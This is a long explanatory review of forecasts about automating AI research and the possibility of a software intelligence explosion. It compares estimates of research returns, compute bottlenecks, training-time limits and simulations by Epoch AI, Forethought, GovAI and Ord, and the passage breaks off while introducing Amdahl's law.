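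Christiano reached this view without coming to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Weaker systems came before stronger ones, roughly as he had predicted, but he says his most obvious mistake was expecting everything to move much more slowly than it did. He also doubts that people have made good use of the warning from those weaker systems. He thinks AI companies are not secure enough to hold back a powerful system without someone stealing it, and that their risk assessments may not detect trouble in time.

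### Decades of diffusion

The best-known case for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. It could transform society, but they expect people to stay in control of it and absorb it gradually.

Their argument separates invention, application and diffusion. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the large language model as an example of an invention and a code editor that uses one as an example of an application. Building the editor takes further work because there is a big gap between a capable model and a useful product. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people change how they work to take advantage of it. New inventions can come quickly without speeding up the later stages much.

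History gives some support for this. Electricity took nearly 40 years to have a visible effect on productivity, partly because owners had to reorganise their factories to benefit from it. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

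On this view, hospitals, courts, companies and regulators would make thousands of decisions about AI over several decades and could correct most of their mistakes, so there is no limited window for strategic decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of harm. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

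In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up misunderstandings. Interest in their original essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, apparently because the model disappointed people. They found this strange because their thesis is mainly about how long people take to put AI to use, so one disappointing model does little to confirm it. By the same reasoning, one impressive model would do little to refute it. They acknowledge that their view can seem almost tautological, but think it worth stating because so many people believe in superintelligence instead. It is therefore hard to know what they would count as evidence against their view.

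The best reply from those who expect a short window is that AI research needs hardly any diffusion. A company can use a better model to help develop the next one without persuading customers or regulators. Hacking and some military uses may not need much diffusion either. A government that wants to break into a rival's networks doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change within months, but a weaker reason to doubt that power could shift that quickly between a few companies and governments.

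One of the less useful replies, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. They may, but that has no bearing on whether the essay is true.

### Automating ordinary work first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect far larger eventual effects from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they also expect the transition to be long and visible. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that people overestimate the importance of research and development. Between 1988 and 2022, privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, and public research added perhaps as much again. Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year, so research accounted for only about a fifth of that growth. Around half came from giving workers more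 capital, such as machines and buildings.

The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that automating ordinary work would create much more value than automating research. The larger economy could then reinvest its output, which might eventually make growth at least ten times faster than today.

They expect many ordinary jobs to be automated first, too. They considered 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. The rest involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs. They also think that automating AI research without expanding the supply of computing power would probably not speed up progress dramatically.

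If they are right, AI will put large numbers of people out of work before it causes explosive growth or rapid scientific progress, and public opinion will have changed profoundly by then. Governments would make their decisions over several years or even decades, under pressure from voters who had seen what AI could do, instead of having to respond to a secret breakthrough at one company.

Their figures show where growth has come from, but not which decisions would matter most. Research could account for a small share of AI's economic value and still produce the system that gives one government or company a decisive advantage. Much of the value might also come after someone had gained that advantage.

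Erdil and Barnett's argument about the order of automation also fits medicine better than AI research. AI researchers mostly write code and run experiments on computers, and they rarely handle tissue samples. By February 2026, according to Hyperdimensional, the leading American AI companies had begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering, while most shop workers and estate agents still had their jobs. Erdil and Barnett were writing about full automation of research, which hasn't happened yet, so they may still be right about the last and hardest parts.

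### Automation that the public may not notice

Ball, who wrote that essay, expects no single event to mark the automation of AI research. He predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading company would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems.

Ball compares faster AI progress to a sports car passing a bystander at 300 miles an hour, just after another passed at 200. The difference is enormous to anyone in the car, but the bystander may not see it. Most people already can't keep up with AI progress, so they might not notice if it became much faster. Pundits might even declare that automated research had failed to live up to its promises. Ball calls this the bearish scenario. In the other scenario, the second car can fly, meaning that AI systems change the nature of AI itself. The people in charge can explain what the systems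 did, but they didn't do it themselves. Ball doesn't claim to know which scenario will happen.

Someone who expects a short window can accept all this, because automation is gradual in *AI 2027* too. Gradual automation is a greater problem for a government that promises to step in once AI has automated AI research, since there may be no clear moment to act.

### What 25 researchers thought

The people who build these systems also disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits.

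Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints such as a shortage of computing power, so at least 11 did both. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. The most common worries were that automated research would make every other risk from AI worse, and that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

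Most of those who worked at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher rejected the "all or nothing" view and expected change to be much more gradual. Fifteen people distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

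The interviewees had their own explanations for the divide. Company researchers have watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, and their managers encourage them to discuss what might come next. Academics work in a more sceptical culture, where someone who talks about an intelligence explosion may come across as a crackpot. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and those companies need to impress investors. Field and colleagues can't determine which group has the better judgement.

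They also asked whether companies would release AI systems that could greatly speed up research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve these systems for themselves. On either count, many of the researchers expected the public to learn about the most important advances late.

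The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the final 25 through professional contacts or recommendations. The interviews took place a year before the advances that changed Christiano's mind. None of the 14 main questions was about how long the transition would take, so the people who doubted explosive growth could have expected the transition to last two years or forty.

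## Whether AI labour grows faster than research gets harder

Automated research would keep accelerating only if the AI workforce grew faster than new ideas became harder to find.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, illustrates this with an imaginary company. Its fixed stock of chips can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to make the AI twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, two researchers write them in a month and a half. If the doubling after that takes four and a half papers, four researchers need just over a month. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so an endless series would fit into eight months.

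If the second doubling instead takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months. Progress slows because the research gets harder faster than the workforce grows. Progress would neither speed up nor slow down if each doubling took exactly twice as much research as the one before.

### The equation behind the forecasts

Many forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how a whole economy produces new ideas. Chan and colleagues write it like this:

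dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it is improving. E is research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their speed and skill.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve its software by the same percentage every year. At any higher value, that yearly percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

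Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software, which is E^λ divided by A^β. The rate rises with research labour, E, and falls as research gets harder with increasing A. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

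If λ is larger than β, each improvement in software raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, software keeps growing at a steady percentage. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Researchers usually express the comparison as the ratio r = λ/β, so the threshold is 1. r is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The imaginary company's r is about 1.7 in the case where its progress speeds up and about 0.6 in the case where its progress slows down.

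The step that ties E to A is exact only if A measures how little computing power a finished AI system needs to run. Most data instead cover training efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. Better training efficiency makes a company's AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume the effective amount of labour still rises in proportion, but concede this is questionable. They also leave out the computing power researchers need for experiments.

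### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, but the equation also applies to human researchers, so people can estimate r from history. If software improves by a steady percentage each year, research labour must be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Then r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour. For example, if software efficiency doubled three times while research labour doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

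Eth and Davidson relied most on an analysis of image recognition by Epoch AI. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch compared this with growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at about 1.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

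Eth and Davidson then adjusted for two things these figures miss. Companies also improve models after the main training run, and some new abilities don't show up as efficiency. Eth and Davidson thought each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two, which took their best guess to between 1 and 4. But the researchers in the historical data had more hardware every year, so for the case where hardware is held fixed, they lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2. They still thought a software intelligence explosion was at least decently likely, although this range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold.

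In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates of r for three fields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research labour and measured software progress with existing estimates of efficiency gains. Their central values for r range from about 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1.

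Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate that doesn't depend on papers. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research input, roughly its share of research spending. Over a similar period, the training efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold. The result is lower than their estimate from papers largely because OpenAI has expanded so quickly, which means that more research went into the same software gains.

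The most recent estimate is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) by Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI. He mainly looked at the cost of running AI, which determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. He estimated that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks rises about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the growth rates is 1.07.

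| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, as cited by Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI, as cited by Tadepalli |
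| AI systems on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

The ranges for chess and for AI systems on fixed tasks are 95% intervals, and the others are 90% intervals. Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is evidence for acceleration. But the six estimates overlap a good deal in data and method, so they are closer to two or three independent pieces of evidence. Epoch AI produced most of them, and the two for image recognition and computer vision cover nearly the same subject.

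### How quickly progress would accelerate

As an example, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency. The second takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

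The example becomes strange soon after that. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 76% as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings takes 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 18.75 months. The first nine take 17.2 months, so unlimited further growth would have to happen in the remaining 1.6 months.

The example is more useful for its first year than for its last month, because the infinite growth at the end need not be taken literally. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects infinite growth. He also shows that the infinity comes from the choice of equation. If software improved in proportion to A × log(A), for example, growth would be faster than exponential but never infinite. Economists use powers of A because they are convenient, and nobody has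 data that could tell the two equations apart.

Even the first year depends heavily on the inputs. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although one would expect them to get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents like this unrealistic. They say their data can't establish λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which the data can't establish.

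The table below repeats the calculation with other values but the same first doubling of 4.5 months. The second row keeps r at 1.39 but lowers λ to 0.6, a value that Davidson uses in later work. The third keeps β at 1.01 but sets the difference between the exponents to only 0.1.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time until then | Time for all later growth |
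|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 9 | 17 months | 1.6 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 89% | 20 | About 3 years | 4 months |
| 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 93% | 33 | About 5 years | 7 months |

An r of 1.10 would count as a software intelligence explosion on most definitions, but people might not notice much acceleration for the first few years. Software would have to become about ten billion times better before progress was ten times as fast, compared with about 500 times better in the original example. Software may not have that much room to improve. So an r above 1 isn't enough to show that years of progress would take months.

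All three rows start from today's pace, as if AI took over from human researchers without increasing the amount of research. They leave out an initial jump in pace, which could matter more than r. If the far larger AI workforce immediately sped up progress eightfold, the first doubling in the original example would take about 17 days, and progress would be more than ten times today's pace by the end. After a jump that large, progress could be very fast for a while even if r were below 1.

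### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulate this jump in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also for Forethought. They imagine AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. The company's computing power stays fixed, and nobody stops to check for safety problems or take legal advice.

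The simulation has three main inputs. Davidson and Houlden drew values at random from the ranges below and ran it many times.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for better software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

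A less important fourth input measures how much researchers working in parallel hold each other up.

Much of the evidence for the immediate speed-up comes from the guesses of five AI researchers. Their estimates of how much faster overall progress would become ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so they convert the average into a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic calculation gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

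Their value for r involves several more judgements. They start from Epoch's 1.4 for image recognition and double it, because a more efficiently trained AI is also a better researcher. They raise it again, to about 4, for improvements that companies make after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3 because the supply of computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for ideas that work only on larger hardware. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because they expect good ideas to be scarcer by 2030. The result, 1.2, is close to the original 1.4 because the large increases and cuts nearly cancel out. Without the two increases, the cuts for computing power and hardware alone would have brought r to about 0.6.

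They also set a ceiling on how good software can get. Each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. In a run that starts at the median of 1.2, r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Progress then stops accelerating, although it may still be much faster than today.

| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
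|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| Ten years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

These are years of overall AI progress, from both software and computing power, but only software improves in the simulation. Three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden note that it took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to ChatGPT. This time, they expect to start from AI that already matches the best human researchers. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as the recent pace and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a completely new approach to AI. They roughly estimate a one-in-five chance of an explosion faster than the central forecast behind *AI 2027*.

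The one-year results depend little on the feedback loop. Three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as now. Davidson and Houlden assume that equal ratios are equally likely, which puts about 60% of the values in the range for the immediate speed-up above six. Ten years of progress in one requires software to improve 20 times as fast, and about 17% of the values are above that. The simulation produced almost the same percentages, so its results would have been much the same if the pace had jumped once and then stayed constant. Over a year, the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

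The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. If the pace stayed constant, only about 20% of runs would fit three years of progress into four months, compared with 40% in the simulation, and none would fit ten years of progress into that time. Whether the window could be as short as a few months therefore depends heavily on r. For a window of a year, the immediate speed-up matters more than r, and the best evidence for its size is a few guesses.

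### The weakest inputs

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their results depend on guesswork and tell readers not to trust the exact numbers. The clearest example is their estimate of the ceiling on software. They start by comparing AI with people, who seem to need far less computing to learn than AI systems do. Then they list ways AI could learn more efficiently than people. For instance, higher-quality data might give a gain of 3 to 300 times, and fundamentally better learning algorithms 3 to 30 times. They don't explain why the second range stops at 30 rather than 300.

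Multiplying all the high guesses together gave an upper limit of 14 orders of magnitude above human learning (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). They lowered the limit to 10 orders of magnitude because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. That may well be sensible, but the range is still based on guesses, and running a simulation thousands of times doesn't make it more accurate. The largest historical gain they mention is about two orders of magnitude in three years.

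A second version of the simulation shows how much such choices matter. In it, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. Because the run begins earlier, Davidson and Houlden assume a higher median r of 1.7 and more room for improvement. The chance of three years of progress in one year stays at about 60%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from just under 20% to about 30%. They think the higher inputs probably explain the increase.

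Ranges can also make a conclusion look better supported than it is. Davidson and Houlden put the odds that progress will accelerate after the jump at about 60%. That figure is the share of their range for r that lies above 1. If they had set the range a third lower, from about 0.27 to 2.4, the odds would have been about 40%.

### Why history may be a poor guide to r

The data on research labour are poor. Ho and Whitfill say they counted papers, while Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors. With either count, it is hard to decide which work to include, because ideas move between fields. Modern language models, for example, use a technique inspired by computer vision research, but a count of language papers leaves out that research. Including all of the neighbouring fields would add many papers that had nothing to do with language models.

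These omissions bias r only if the number of uncounted researchers grew at a different rate from the number counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, estimates based only on companies overstate the growth in labour, and the true r is higher than their OpenAI figure of 0.96.

The software measure is little better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. They suspect that it may have sped up when companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

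The equation also treats research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace one brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this would make some number of first-year computer science students better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. Treating labour this way could make r too high or too low. Smarter researchers might find ideas that no number of ordinary ones could, which would make the feedback loop stronger. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so the loop would be weaker if intelligence is what matters.

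Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the efficiency with which it does them. Both have to improve fast enough for a software intelligence explosion. His central estimates put the share of tasks well above the threshold and efficiency just above it. When he drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and too old to support a precise figure.

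His more useful finding is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but 85% of the fastest fifth led to one. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

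Forecasters also now use the equation in conditions very different from those for which economists developed it. Jones wanted to explain economies where the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automated research could multiply the workforce a thousandfold in a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much work can happen at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce would make almost any amount of progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't do this in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The equation therefore probably overstates the speed-up from a sudden, enormous increase in labour, but this argument is less relevant to whether a smaller speed-up would continue.

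Perhaps the most serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover, so researchers may get credit for progress that came from having more chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains when companies train models with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains otherwise. If many past discoveries were like this, r would be lower in a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips stays fixed.

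Treating computing power as a separate input could reverse the conclusion. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one common assumption, it would cut all their estimates of r by a factor of three and put every one below 1. But the historical data don't show whether that assumption is right, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of the same analysis. Ho and Whitfill therefore want to run experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring each group's progress.

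## Whether compute, training time and remaining human tasks would slow progress

Automated researchers will still need chips for experiments, will have to wait for new models to finish training, and may depend on people for some of the work. Even if the AI workforce grows faster than research gets harder, any of these could keep progress well below the pace that r alone implies.

### Compute for experiments

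Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A larger research workforce could make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully and testing ideas on smaller models. But if every promising idea needs a test that uses a lot of compute, adding researchers only leaves more ideas waiting for chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If research labour L and compute C start with equal shares, research output is:

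output = (½ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Equal shares mean that, at the start, 1% more of either input raises output by about half a per cent. If labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays at 1, an elasticity of 0.5 makes the inner exponent −1 and output 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100), about twice the original. An elasticity of 2 makes the inner exponent ½ and output (½ + ½ × 10)², about 30 times the original.

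| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 900 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 30 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 times | 240 times | No ceiling |

Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that 900 times as much labour would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. If we ignore duplicated work, this corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of about 0.8. So progress could speed up a lot at first even if labour and compute are complements, as long as they are only weak ones. But there would then be a limit to how much extra researchers could speed it up without more compute.

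The ceiling matters most after the jump. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1, progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. That would mean a human team of constant size could set off an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

They tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' spending. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have bought much more compute per employee. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts come from a business database. Pay figures come from company accounts where available, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites.

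In their first version, research depends on the number of employees and the raw amount of compute. Each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models, and the elasticity is then −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

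The two versions interpret the same history differently. A unit of computation got cheaper, but the best models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than pay. Companies were switching to an input that had become cheap if raw compute matters, but if near-frontier experiments matter, they kept buying something increasingly expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

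How much compute limits research depends on how large experiments have to be to be useful. Suppose a company tests its ideas on models a thousandth the size of its best one. If models of that original size remain informative as the best models grow, compute limits research less and less. If test models always have to be a thousandth the size of the latest model, experiments grow along with it. Better algorithms wouldn't help in that case, because they would make experiments and full training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

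The data are too weak to decide this. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second version therefore uses training compute to help explain a quantity they calculated from training compute, and it treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant. They acknowledge that its result could be badly wrong.

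The first version also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. Even at 0.89, with equal shares, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about sevenfold, and the ceiling would be more than 300 times the original output. Only the second version gives a strong reason to doubt a large initial jump.

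The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that companies already extrapolate from very small models to very large ones, and that more research might improve the extrapolation. Automated researchers might also make each experiment more efficient, turn to approaches that need less compute, or find some improvements without running experiments. But small tests can miss ideas that, like the transformer, help only at large scale, and nobody knows how many such ideas remain.

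Companies will also keep buying chips. Forecasters hold the number of chips fixed to isolate the effect of software, but with an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold increase in compute would raise the ceiling from two to eight times the original output. The increase would help less if experiments have to grow with the best models, because the company would use much of the added compute to train larger models. Automated researchers also run on chips that the company could use for experiments, so running more of them leaves less compute for experiments.

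A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change code and quickly measure the result. It suits biology less well, because the feedback often comes from slow and expensive laboratory work. A data shortage could therefore hold AI back in some fields while leaving AI research largely unaffected.

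### Waiting for training runs

Most forecasters use an equation in which software improves continuously and every small gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a better model can't help build its successor until it has finished training. Ord therefore treats the feedback loop as a series of rounds, each with its own generation time, and asks when growth could still head towards a vertical asymptote, meaning it would reach infinity by a particular date.

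It could do so only if infinitely many rounds fitted in before that date. Suppose the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, and infinitely many of them take six months in total. If instead the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, about 30 rounds fit into the first year, but there is no date by which infinitely many are complete. The time per round therefore has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite.

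The size of the improvement in each round matters little to whether growth becomes infinite. Ord shows that even small, equal steps would add up to infinity in a finite time if the rounds shrank fast enough. If each round took at least a week, there would be at most 52 in a year, and their combined improvement would be finite however large each one was. He thinks it very unlikely that the length of a round could get arbitrarily close to zero. Very fast but finite growth is therefore much more likely than the infinities in the standard equation.

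This doesn't show that progress would be slow. If each generation took three months, about as long as a long training run, there would be four a year. The table compares different gains per generation with the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use, which is a little over sixfold growth a year.

| Software gain in each three-month generation | Gain over a year | Speed-up on the recent pace |
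|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 256 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 10,000 times | 5 times |
| 100 times | 100 million times | 10 times |

If each training run takes three months, a year has room for four generations of models. To fit three years of software progress into that year, each model would have to be four times as efficient as the last. To fit in ten years of progress, each would have to be 100 times as efficient. The largest historical gain that Davidson and Houlden mention is about 100-fold, and it took three years. Three-month training runs are therefore a serious obstacle to a tenfold speed-up but a fairly weak one to a threefold speed-up.

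If each generation of models brought large gains, society would go from one model to a much more capable one without experiencing anything in between. Ord worries that this would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

The usual reply to the retraining objection is that companies don't have to train a new model from scratch every time. They can repeatedly improve the same model through post-training (further training after the main run) or by giving it better tools. Some of these loops can take seconds, such as when an agent redesigns its scaffold, the software that organises its work and connects it to tools. But Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same, because they cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research.

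More efficient training could also shorten the loop. If new software needs half as much computation to produce a model of a given quality, the company can train an equally good model in half the time. But any gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model. If training takes three months, a fourfold gain in efficiency would let the company do the equivalent of four times as much computation in the same three months, or twice as much in six weeks. If it always chose the shorter run, and found another fourfold gain each time, its rounds would last three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on. Eth and Davidson considered a process like this in their Forethought report, though Ord notes that they didn't suggest it could go on indefinitely.

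The two methods could probably bring generation times well under three months. How far they could shorten them is unclear, as Chan and colleagues concede, and there are no direct data on how much slow processes would delay an automated research programme.

### What a minimum generation time means for the window

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through distinct phases, which he numbers from 0, if generation time has a minimum and each round multiplies software quality by about the same factor.

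| Phase | What happens | How software grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponentially, at a human pace |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work, and generation time falls towards machine speed | Faster than exponentially |
| 2 | AI does all the research, and generation time is close to its floor | Exponentially, at a much higher rate |
| 3 | Software approaches a limit | More and more slowly, until it levels off |

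The window opens at full or nearly full automation, roughly when phase 1 gives way to phase 2. On this account, much of the acceleration has happened by then, and progress afterwards is very fast but fairly steady. Under the standard equation, by contrast, the largest changes come in the final weeks.

Ord doesn't estimate how long any phase would last, but if the pace is steady, the length of the window depends only on that pace and on how much progress separates the first fully automated researchers from AI that people can't steer. If that gap is five years of progress at the ordinary pace, the window lasts six months at ten times that pace and 20 months at three times. The size of the gap matters as much as the pace, and it is at least as hard to estimate, because nobody knows how capable AI would have to be before people lost control of it.

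AI might also reach phase 3 while people can still steer it, since the explosion could stall well below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists possible causes, such as the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. Even an optimal neural network might be far less capable than the best AI that the same chips could run. A stall would give governments far more time, but they couldn't count on it.

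Ord's argument is therefore a strong objection to the idea of literally infinite progress, but it gives little reason to doubt that the time left for strategic decisions could be short. He acknowledges that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

### Tasks that still need people

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies this rule to science. If AI can do a fraction f of the work S times as fast, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S) times as fast.

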